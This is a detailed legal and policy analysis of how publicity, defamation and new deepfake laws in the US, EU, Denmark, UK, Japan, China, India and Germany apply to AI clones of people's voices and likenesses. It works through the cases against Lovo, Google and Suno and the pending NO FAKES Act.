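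### The statutes in Tennessee, California and New York

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, which took effect in July 2024, defines a voice as any sound that people can readily identify and attribute to a particular person, whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. It therefore covers imitations like the one in Midler's case, which California's statute did not cover.

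The act also extends liability beyond advertising. Anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public is liable if they know the person hasn't authorised it, so the act could apply to someone who posts a clone as a joke. A company is liable if it distributes software whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a person's photo, voice or likeness without authorisation. The act exempts news, commentary, satire and parody, as far as the constitutional right to free speech protects them. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists who have exclusive contracts with them.

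| State | Protection for the living | Protection for the dead | Minimum award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Against commercial use, knowing publication of an unauthorised voice or likeness, and tools made mainly to produce one | For ten years, then for as long as the heirs keep using the identity commercially | None |
| California | Against knowing use of a name, voice, signature, photo or likeness on products or in advertising | For 70 years, including against digital replicas in films, shows and recordings | $750, or $10,000 for a dead person's digital replica |
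| New York | Against use of a name, picture or voice in advertising or trade without written consent | For 40 years, including against some digital replicas of performers | None for the living, $2,000 for the dead |

"Digital replica" is the statutes' term for a realistic computer-made imitation of a person's voice or appearance. Under California's definition, the imitation must be "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as the person. It must also show a performance that the person didn't give, or one they gave that someone has since fundamentally changed.

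California's and New York's provisions on digital replicas do little for someone like the teacher. They mainly protect the dead, and only those whose identity has commercial value or who performed for a living. For living people, both states have restricted contracts that let a company use a replica in place of work the person would have done. Since the beginning of 2025, such a clause has been unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union. This helps a voice actor who signed a vague agreement, but not a person who was cloned without being offered a contract.

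### What survived in Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, the voice actors suing Lovo over clones of their voices, are not famous either. They say the clients who hired them wanted the recordings for research and for testing radio scripts. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), Lovo sold the clones under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", and customers used them in podcasts and advertisements.

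In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let the actors pursue claims for breach of contract and claims under the state's consumer protection law and publicity statute. The publicity ruling is the most useful for other people, because the judge accepted that a law prompted by a flour poster can cover a computer-made copy of a voice. The law blog AI Law and Policy explains that the contract claim survived because the actors could point to written messages setting out the main terms of their deals. That claim is less useful to a podcast guest cloned by a stranger, because the two would have exchanged no such messages.

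The judge dismissed the actors' federal trademark claims, and only a narrow copyright claim about Sage's original recordings survived. Trademark law protects signs that identify who made or endorsed a product. It poorly suits these actors because customers had never heard their names. Someone who bought "Kyle Snow" wanted a pleasant voice and was not relying on Lehrman's endorsement. Celebrities may do better with trademark claims because customers recognise them.

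These rulings mean only that the claims are good enough to go ahead. The actors still have to prove what Lovo did.

### Is resemblance enough without copying?

David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, a US national radio programme, for years. In 2024 colleagues and listeners began telling him that Google was using his voice in NotebookLM, which turns a user's documents into a podcast with two synthetic hosts. He sued in January 2026. Google denies copying him and says it based the male voice on a paid professional actor, according to Creative Collaboration's *Google responds to claim that it stole David Greene's voice* (2026).

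Greene's complaint in *Greene v. Google* (2026) includes a test by a company that makes voice-recognition software. The company compared Greene's recordings with the NotebookLM voice and reported a score of 53% to 60%. Its scale runs from −100% to 100%, and it treats anything above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that the speaker is the same. Other hosts from the same radio network scored much lower. The company's chief executive concluded that Google had trained the voice on Greene.

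The test is some evidence of resemblance, but that conclusion goes too far. Greene had his voice tested because people had already noticed the similarity, so a high score is less surprising than it would be for a host picked at random. If one broadcaster in a thousand would score that high by chance, about five in a group of 5,000 would. A comparison with the actor Google says it hired would be far more informative, as would one with several hundred male broadcasters from other networks.

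Besides the training theory, Greene argues that Google deliberately made the voice sound like his, "regardless of the precise technical means used". *Midler* supports him here, since nobody copied a recording of her either. But *Midler* was about deliberate imitation, so it may not help him if the actor simply sounds like him and nobody at Google was aiming for that. Intent also mattered in 1984, when a New York court barred a fashion company from using a lookalike of Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis in an advertisement, because the company had hired the woman for the resemblance. The case against Google may therefore depend on casting notes, internal messages and lists of training data. *The Sound of a Lawsuit* (Weintraub Tobin, 2026) likewise predicts that the training data and "knowing use" will be central.

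Google first tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that Greene was complaining about copied recordings and that federal copyright law displaced his state claims. Judge Charles Breyer sent the case back to state court in July. He reasoned in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) that Greene was suing over the program's output, and that copyright can cover a particular performance but not a voice. If Google had sold clips of Greene's old shows, copyright might well have displaced the claims. Google also argued that *Midler* applied only to human mimics. Breyer rejected this because that ruling was about imitating a voice, whoever or whatever does it.

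*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October a California state judge overruled Google's demurrer. A demurrer is a request to dismiss a case because the alleged facts would not break the law even if true. Greene can now try to prove his allegations. No court has yet found that the voice is his, or that Google meant it to sound like him.

### Is the toolmaker or the user responsible?

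Google chose the voice in NotebookLM, Lovo chose which voices to sell, and Grammarly chose to put Julia Angwin's name on its advice. Responsibility is harder to assign when the user picks the person to imitate.

On 31 August 2026 the country singer Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed a proposed class action against the AI music company Suno under several states' publicity laws. Some of them are also suing under the Illinois biometric law. The four allege that users can type a musician's name and get songs, descriptions and cover art that evoke that musician. Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026) quotes their claim that Suno built its model to "index musicians by name".

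Suno asked the court to dismiss the case in early November. The Tokyo Ticker (2026), in *Your voice is not a genre*, summarises its main defences:

- The user writes the prompt, so any use of a musician's name is the user's act.
- Suno's software replaces artists' names with descriptions of a genre.
- The training data has no field for an artist's name.
- Nobody owns a musical style.

The musicians responded on 24 November with an amended complaint that added 16 acts, including The Chicks. It also targets Suno's newest model, which the company says it trained only on licensed music. The next day, the judge denied Suno's motion "in light of the amended complaint". The motion addressed a complaint that no longer applied, so the judge did not decide who was right, though some headlines treated the denial as a victory for the musicians. Suno can make the same arguments against the new complaint.

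Suno's first defence has some force. Nobody sues a guitar maker when a tribute act plays its guitars, and a company can't foresee everything its users will type. But a guitar doesn't produce a finished song in response to somebody's name. Suno's user contributes a few words, and any imitation comes almost entirely from Suno's model. The company also earns money from people who subscribe to make imitations.

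The second defence could also hurt Suno. To replace a name with a genre description, the software has to recognise the name and have a suitable description for it, which sounds like an index. But a company trying to prevent imitations might build the same thing. Whether the filter works matters more than whether it exists. The musicians could test it by playing listeners some songs made with a name and others made with only the genre description that replaces it, then asking who is singing. If listeners named Isbell equally rarely for both, Suno would have a good answer to the claim about his voice, though perhaps not to the claim about his name.

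Elvis Presley's rights holders also sued Suno in federal court in California, invoking the ELVIS Act, according to Entangled Text's *Elvis rights holders and Eminem's publisher file separate suits against Suno* (2026). They would probably struggle to use the act's rule about tools, because most people don't use Suno to imitate Presley or any other particular person, so producing unauthorised voices is hardly its "primary purpose". A website offering hundreds of ready-made models of named singers would be much easier to sue under that rule. Presley's rights holders have a better chance with the rule against knowingly making someone's voice available to the public, if they can show that Suno knew what its model was producing.

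Platforms have a further defence, because a 1996 federal law protects them from most lawsuits over what their users post. American appeals courts disagree about whether the law blocks publicity claims under state law. It probably gives less protection to a company whose own model made the material. Developers already face defamation suits over what their models produce. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July a court ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements generated by its AI.

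### Where does style end and identity begin?

Isbell and the other musicians object to the use of their identities. They accept part of Suno's fourth defence, since they don't claim to own country music or any other genre. FindLaw notes that their case also doesn't depend on Suno having reproduced a particular recording. Their claim is difficult because other singers are free to borrow some of what makes a singer recognisable, such as phrasing.

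The jury instruction in Waits's case offers a workable boundary between borrowing a style and imitating a person. A gravelly voice counts as an imitation of Waits if it makes his fans believe they are hearing him, but not if it only reminds people of him. Whether fans believe this is a question of fact, which researchers can test on listeners. The boundary also protects new singers, who nearly always remind people of someone.

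American courts haven't always kept to that boundary. In 1992 the appeals court that decided *Midler* let the game show presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig beside a board like the one on her show. Nobody could have mistaken the robot for White, but the court held that evoking her identity was enough, and a jury awarded her about $403,000. One of the judges who wanted to rehear the case objected that this gave celebrities control over anything that reminds people of them. He was right to worry, because if the same rule applied to music generators, it would be hard to use one to make a song in any genre with a dominant star.

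A name in a prompt identifies someone with certainty, even if the output resembles nobody. The musicians may therefore have one claim about Suno's use of their names to attract customers and a separate one about how the songs sound, and they could win the first but lose the second.

A clone's realism also affects whether free speech law protects it. California courts ask whether a work turns someone's likeness into something new or mostly reproduces it. Video game companies lost under this test when they put accurate versions of college athletes into sports games. A realistic clone that does what its target is known for, such as a singer's clone that sings, would probably fail too. A clone in an obvious satire has a better chance of being protected.

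### Decisions in other countries

Kenjiro Tsuda, a Japanese voice actor known for his deep voice, asked the Tokyo District Court to order the removal of over 180 TikTok videos about urban legends and the paranormal. He said the anonymous account that posted them, which had more than 200,000 followers, had used a clone of his voice as the narrator. The defence argued that the voice sounded like Tsuda's but wasn't his, according to Yamaguchi (2026), in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*.

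On 30 September 2026 the court dismissed his claim because the account had already closed, leaving nothing to delete. But Presiding Judge Aya Takahashi called the human voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait", and said that exploiting its commercial appeal without permission can infringe publicity rights. Both accounts of the decision call it a first for Japan.

Reports differ on whether the court decided that the videos infringed Tsuda's own rights. Yamaguchi's report for the Associated Press, based on a court document, treats the judge's remarks as being about Tsuda's voice in particular. The Tokyo Ticker, relying on a music trade publication, writes that the court left the matter undecided. The Tokyo Ticker is probably right, because a judge who dismisses a case because there is nothing left to delete doesn't need to decide whether the deleted videos were lawful.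 The ruling is best read as a general rule that other voice actors can use. Japan's economy ministry is considering adding voices to the country's unfair competition law.

In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court went further, holding that a person's rights in her voice extend to an AI version if people can still recognise her from its tone, intonation and way of speaking. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which gave the recordings to a software company to make a text-to-speech voice. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings, but that didn't entitle it to have her voice cloned. The two companies had to apologise and pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. Other companies that had resold or used the voice didn't have to pay, because they had no reason to know anything was wrong.

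Indian judges have been the quickest to act against tools for cloning people. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court ordered several companies and websites to stop offering AI versions of the singer Arijit Singh's voice, and criticised them for enabling users to imitate him. In 2023 the Delhi High Court protected the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and a catchphrase. Both were interim orders, which judges can issue before the defendants have presented a full defence. Such orders can stop a clone within days, but they are weaker evidence of what a court would decide after a trial.

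In Germany, personality rights protect everyone, and fame mostly affects how much money a person can get. In August 2025 a Berlin court awarded €4,000 to the actor who dubs Bruce Willis into German because a YouTuber had used an AI voice resembling his. The award was roughly what the YouTuber would have paid for a licence for two videos. The YouTuber argued that the voice was synthetic, but the court saw no important difference between a software imitation and a human one when listeners would think of the same man.

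| Country | Does a recognisable imitation count? | Who was responsible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, as a general rule | Not decided | Claim dismissed, because the videos were gone |
| China | Yes | The supplier of the recordings and the software company | Apology and 250,000 yuan |
| India | Yes, in interim orders | Included companies that offered the tools | Orders to stop |
| Germany | Yes | The user who published the videos | €4,000 |

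All four countries therefore treat a recognisable imitation much as the court did in *Midler*. They differ much more on who should be liable for it, though partly because of whom each plaintiff sued.

### What the teacher could win

The teacher's claim would be strongest if a tutoring company put a cloned picture of her in an advert. In California she could ask for her actual losses or $750, whichever was greater, plus any profits the company made from using her face. She might be able to show that parents trust her and that the company knew it, but her losses would probably be small. California also makes the loser pay the winner's legal costs in these cases, so if she lost, she could owe far more than $750. She would have only a year to sue in New York.

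If a company sold her voice as one of its stock voices, the Lovo decision would help her in New York, where she wouldn't need to be a professional. In Tennessee she would have to show that people could readily identify the voice as hers. Her pupils and colleagues could identify it, but it isn't clear how many people must recognise a voice for it to count as identifiable. If a judge required recognition by the general public, nearly everyone would be unprotected.

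Publicity law is much less useful for the harms she is most likely to suffer, because most of them aren't commercial. If a pupil posted a fake recording of her insulting a child, she would have a stronger claim under defamation law, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. A private person in the United States usually has to prove only that the defendant was careless, while a public figure or official has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. But some courts treat teachers in state schools as public officials, which would make her case harder.

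Wells-Edwards recommends a related claim, false light, which covers false portrayals that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. It doesn't require damage to her reputation, so it could help if a fake video showed her weeping over her divorce, which is humiliating but wouldn't make anyone think less of her. Some states, including New York, don't recognise false light. Neither claim would usually succeed against an obvious parody, because nobody would take it as a statement of fact.

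The former pupil with a private chatbot would probably not be liable under any of these American laws, because he doesn't sell or publish anything. If he put the chatbot online under her name, Tennessee's act still might not apply, because it protects a name only against commercial use and a text chatbot has no voice or face.

Even a good claim is worth bringing only if the teacher can find the defendant and the defendant can pay. If the clone came from an anonymous account, she would first have to ask a court to make the platform identify the account's owner, who might be abroad. A pupil would be easier to find but probably has no money. Lawyers are more likely to take her case for a share of the winnings if a company has cloned thousands of people and she can sue on behalf of them all, as Angwin hopes to do against Grammarly's owner.

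## What do the new laws on AI replicas forbid, and what do critics object to?

Publicity law would rarely help a teacher whose pupil posts a fake nude of her, because the pupil usually makes no money from it. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with fake sexual images first, because hardly anyone defends them. Laws against realistic clones in general have been much harder to pass, and the main American and Danish proposals were still bills in early December 2026.

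### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or fake. A fake counts if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real picture. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Making a fake and keeping it private is not an offence under this act.

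Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* explains that platforms must let victims report such images and must remove them within 48 hours. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Platforms had a year to prepare, and the Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce the removal duty since 19 May 2026. If the teacher reported a fake on Friday evening, the platform would have until Sunday evening to remove it. That is fast for a legal remedy, but the whole school might have seen the fake by then.

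Civil liberties groups object that platforms will remove lawful pictures too. The act has no procedure for the person who posted a picture to contest its removal, and it protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. Critics feared that politicians would use it against unflattering posts. That risk is real, but very little political criticism requires a realistic nude image. Platforms are more likely to remove lawful adult material, because they can't easily check within two days whether everyone in it consented.

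### The EU's ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing them in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

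The EU ban is easy to apply to an app built to undress people, but harder to apply to general image models, many of which could produce such a picture if a user got around their safeguards. Under the deal negotiators reached in May, the ban covers both systems sold to undress people in images and those sold without reasonable safety measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures.

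A company that runs its own model can do both, but it is unclear what would count as reasonable safety measures for open-weight models, which users can run and alter on their own computers.

AlgorithmWatch (2026) supported the ban because earlier EU law mainly dealt with the spread of sexual fakes on platforms. The new rule applies earlier, when a company puts the software on the market. But the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so the ban probably doesn't apply to a pupil who makes a fake nude at home. Such cases depend on national criminal law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing sexual fakes when this is likely to cause serious harm.

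Neither the American act nor the EU ban clearly covers a picture of the teacher in a bikini, because it shows no intimate parts or sexual activity. Many of the images researchers counted during the Grok episode showed people in swimwear or underwear. A woman can find such a picture humiliating, but a law that covered every bikini picture would also forbid a lot of harmless editing.

### What a label adds

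The AI Act has also required labels on deepfakes since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that make AI generators must make sure the output carries a machine-readable mark, and organisations that publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Generators already on the market by August had until 2 December to add the marks. For obvious satire or fiction, publishers can place the label where it doesn't spoil the work.

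Labels help people who might otherwise think the clone is real, but they give the cloned person no control. A tutoring company could publish a video of a cloned teacher recommending its lessons, label it as AI-generated, and satisfy this duty without asking her. She would have to rely on data protection law or her country's personality rights to object.

### Has Denmark passed its law?

Denmark wants to give people a right against realistic imitations of their appearance and voice, whether or not the imitation is sexual. Most parties in parliament agreed on the idea in June 2025. An early draft of the law would have required a person's consent before anyone made such an imitation available to the public, and would have protected people until 50 years after their death, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. The government expected the law to take effect in July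 2026.

That date passed without a law. In October the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, presented a new bill that she hoped would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had once turned a photo of Stampe into a video without permission. The bill still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026), and no public reports of its passage had appeared by early December.

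The draft relied on the EU's Digital Services Act for enforcement. That act already requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content, so once Denmark makes unauthorised imitations illegal, a Danish teacher can report one without first going to court. The new bill allows satire, parody and political or social criticism unless it is misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Platform moderators could find that exception hard to apply, because they would have to decide both whether something is satire and how dangerous it is.

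### How far the NO FAKES Act has got

The NO FAKES Act would create a national right in the United States against unauthorised digital replicas. Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn introduced the current bill in May 2026. It is the fourth version in about three years, by Manatt's count in *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously by voice vote on 18 June, according to Donaldson (2026).

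Some disagreement did not show in the vote. Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns about free speech at the same meeting, and Alex Padilla noted the duties the bill would put on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. When Blackburn tried to pass the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September, Cruz alone blocked it (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

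Cruz himself had asked the Senate to pass his Take It Down bill without a formal vote in 2024, but Senator Cory Booker objected, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*. That bill became law the following year, so a bill can still become law after one senator objects. But there were no reports that the NO FAKES Act had passed by early December. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

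### Who would have the right, and who would be liable?

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as amended in committee, gives every individual, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. It defines a digital replica much as California does, as a highly realistic and readily identifiable computer-made imitation.

The main rule applies to anyone who makes an unauthorised replica available to the public, whether or not they earn money from it. It would therefore cover a pupil who posted a fake recording of the teacher insulting a child, a case that publicity law handles badly. It would not apply if the pupil kept the recording private. Labelling the recording as AI-generated would not be a defence.

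The bill makes toolmakers liable in a narrower set of cases, where a product is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of a "specifically identified individual or individuals", has little other commercial use, or is advertised for that purpose. As with Tennessee's rule on tools, it is much easier to hold someone liable for a downloadable model of one named singer than for a service that can clone any voice from a clip. The bill also protects general services of this kind from liability for what their users publish.

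Defendants must also know, or deliberately avoid finding out, that they are dealing with an unauthorised replica. Social networks and similar platforms become liable only after they receive a proper notice or a court order, or deliberately avoid receiving one. The bill sets these minimum awards for unauthorised replicas:

| Who made the replica available | Minimum award |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
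| A company that isn't a platform | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that tried in good faith to follow the removal rules | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that didn't | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work |

A platform in the last row would reach the maximum after 150 showings. If the victim's actual losses and the defendant's profits come to more, the victim can claim those instead. A defendant who loses must also pay the victim's legal fees, but a victim who loses must pay the defendant's fees only if they sued in bad faith. These terms are far better for the teacher than California's, which could leave her with a large legal bill. She would have three years to sue from when she discovered the clone or should have discovered it.

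The bill gives everyone the same basic right, but the committee added a defence for purely coincidental resemblance that applies only if the person isn't publicly known or their likeness has no commercial value. The makers of a synthetic voice could use this defence if it happened to sound like the teacher, but not if it happened to sound like a famous broadcaster with a commercially valuable voice.

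### Notices, exemptions and licences

To get a clone removed, the teacher would send the platform a signed notice giving its location and stating her good-faith belief that it is unauthorised and not exempt. The platform would have to remove it as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to compute a digital fingerprint of the clone and remove matching copies uploaded later. The bill otherwise imposes no duty to search for clones, so she would have to send a new notice for each new fake.

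The person who posted the clone can reply with a counter-notice, an option the sponsors added in 2026 to protect free speech. The counter-notice must explain why the removal was a mistake and have a handwritten signature witnessed by a notary. The platform may restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the other side sues.

The bill exempts news reports, documentaries, biographies, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody under certain conditions. A documentary loses the exemption if it gives the false impression that the person took part. None of these exemptions applies to sexually explicit replicas. The bill also protects libraries, archives and non-commercial work by universities.

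People can license their replicas but can't sell the right itself while they are alive. A licence for a living adult can last up to ten years, and it must be in writing, signed, and reasonably specific about the intended uses. For a child, the limit is five years, a court must approve the licence, and it ends when the child turns 18. Licences under a union agreement that covers digital replicas don't have to follow these rules.

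The right passes to a person's heirs for ten years after death. They can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they have recently authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness. The committee made renewal easier for singers' families by counting a recording still on sale as public use. Martin Luther King Jr. died in 1968, so his estate could keep the right until 2038 if it met the conditions. The family of Jennifer Crecente, murdered in 2006, would probably not get the right, because the bill requires public use in commerce even to revive it so long after a death.

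### The case its supporters make

Supporters argue that everyone should have a legal right to decide what replicas of them say. In *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), Blackburn says AI should not give scammers and predators "a free pass to exploit someone's voice and visual likeness without permission". A national right would also cover people in states with weak publicity laws. The bill would leave in place the ELVIS Act and other state laws that existed by 2 January 2025, but would override many later ones.

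The bill's backers include record companies, film studios, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and YouTube, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. YouTube supports the bill even though it would have to handle many of the notices. A single national procedure might suit it better than dozens of state laws, and it already has software for matching copies of uploaded material.

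Doctors have a different reason to support the bill. The American Medical Association's *Senate panel passes NO FAKES Act; AMA urges Congressional approval* warns that people are using AI to impersonate trusted voices and promote unproven treatments. If a doctor's clone recommends a useless pill, a patient who believes it could lose much more than the doctor, who may lose some reputation. The bill would let the doctor get the video removed without proving financial loss, but the patient could not sue under it.

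### Would platforms remove lawful speech?

NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, and several civil liberties groups object that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid being sued. The incentives support this prediction. Suppose a platform receives a notice about a realistic satirical video and thinks there is a 10% chance that a court would find the video unlawful. Even a platform that follows the rules faces an expected cost of at least

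$$0.10\times \$25{,}000=\$2{,}500$$

if it leaves the video up, before legal fees. Few single videos earn a platform that much, and removing one costs almost nothing.

Supporters can reply that the bill exempts satire and punishes false notices. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim that a video is unauthorised, or sends a notice without considering the exemptions in good faith, owes at least $25,000. That should deter some abuse, especially by large companies that send many notices. But the person who posted the video would have to sue to collect the money, and the penalty doesn't apply to someone who honestly but wrongly thinks a joke isn't satire.

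The NO FAKES Act's counter-notice is also weaker than the similar procedure in American copyright law. The copyright procedure accepts electronic signatures, and a platform that wants to keep its legal protection must normally restore the material within 14 working days. The NO FAKES Act requires a notary and lets the platform decide whether to restore anything. A satirist whose video is taken down ten days before an election can't get it back through this procedure until after the vote. The satirist also has to give the complainant a home or business address.

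Another clause limits a platform's liability to actual damages if the platform reasonably believed the material wasn't a digital replica. This protects a platform that misjudges whether a voice is the teacher's. As worded, it doesn't seem to help one that recognises her voice but reasonably thinks the recording is a parody. Free-speech groups worry most about this case.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that an earlier version of the bill made it too easy to unmask anonymous speakers. The current text still lets a complainant get a subpoena from a court clerk, without a judge weighing the evidence, to make a platform identify an account holder. This would help the teacher if an anonymous account posted a fake of her, but a politician could also use it to identify a critic, although complainants must swear that they will use the information only to protect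 rights under the act.

These objections are stronger against the bill's procedures than against the right itself. Congress could address much of the criticism by dropping the notary requirement, requiring platforms to restore material after a valid counter-notice, and protecting platforms that reasonably judge material to be exempt. Lee, Cruz and Schmitt might still object on constitutional grounds, because a right to control realistic depictions of oneself restricts what other people can publish.

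### Can people sign the right away?

If people can license a right, employers can ask them for it. The law professor Jennifer Rothman has long warned that when rights in a person's identity are transferable, someone else can end up controlling that identity. An actor who needs a job may have little choice but to sign, even if the contract describes every intended use.

The ten-year limit is better than the contracts without any time limit that the bill would invalidate. But the bill doesn't stop a company from asking for another ten years, and "reasonably specific" could allow broad descriptions. A recording made under a licence can stay in use after the licence ends, though new recordings would need a new licence. Continued use is sensible for a finished film, which nobody could sell if an actor could withdraw at any time.

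An app's terms may be the bigger danger for the teacher. The bill requires a signature, but American law often treats a click as one. If a photo app's terms included a fairly specific paragraph about making replicas of its users, a court would have to decide whether her click met the bill's requirements.

### Is the bill too narrow?

Julia Angwin, the journalist suing Grammarly's owner, objects that the bill is too narrow. It protects a person's voice and visual likeness but not their name or way of writing, so it wouldn't have covered the advice Grammarly sold under her name. It also wouldn't help the teacher against a fake email to parents or a chatbot that imitated her blog.

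The gap over names would be fairly easy to close, since state publicity laws already cover the commercial use of a name. Protecting writing is much harder, because few people could identify the teacher from two paragraphs, whereas listeners can often agree on whose voice they are hearing. A broad right in a writing style could also threaten students and novelists who learn by imitating others. A narrower rule against passing off machine-written text as a real person's words would cover the fake email without giving anyone control over a style.

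### The debate in Britain

Britain's criminal law on sexual fakes is stricter than the Take It Down Act, but its protection against other clones is weaker. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a sexual fake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. Britain has no general personality right, so celebrities mostly rely on "passing off", a rule against misleading customers about who made or endorsed a product. Rihanna used it to stop Topshop from selling a T-shirt with her photo, because buyers might have thought she had approved it. The teacher has no commercial reputation of this kind, so passing off would rarely help her.

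In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government asked whether existing law protected people well enough against digital replicas. It acknowledged calls for a personality right but didn't propose one, and said creating one would be a significant step. Performers raised the issue again in an open letter in November 2026. A new right would help them negotiate over clones of their work, but Parliament would face the same choices as Congress about satire, licensing and whether to protect names and writing.

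### Which of these laws cover training?

These measures apply to particular tools, or to making or publishing certain clones. None of them requires a developer to get permission before training a base model on someone's photos or recordings.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Cloning tools | Making a clone | Publishing a clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | In force | Not covered | Not covered | Banned for sexual images |
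| EU nudification ban | In force | Banned if made for sexual fakes or sold without reasonable safeguards | Banned for sexual images, but probably not for private individuals | Left mainly to other laws |
| EU labelling duty | In force | Must mark their output | Not covered | Organisations must add a label |
| English and Welsh criminal law | In force | Left to other rules | Banned for sexual images | Banned for sexual images |
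| Danish bill | Not reported as passed | Not covered in the early draft | Not covered in the early draft | Would need consent |
| NO FAKES Act | Blocked in the Senate in September | Covered if aimed at particular people | Not covered | Would need consent |

The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the teacher won't be able to tell from a summary of billions of web pages whether her blog was among them. The NO FAKES Act could apply to someone who fine-tuned a model on her podcast and distributed it as a tool for imitating her, but not to a company that used the same podcast to train a general speech model. She would still need the GDPR or a biometric privacy law to challenge that company.
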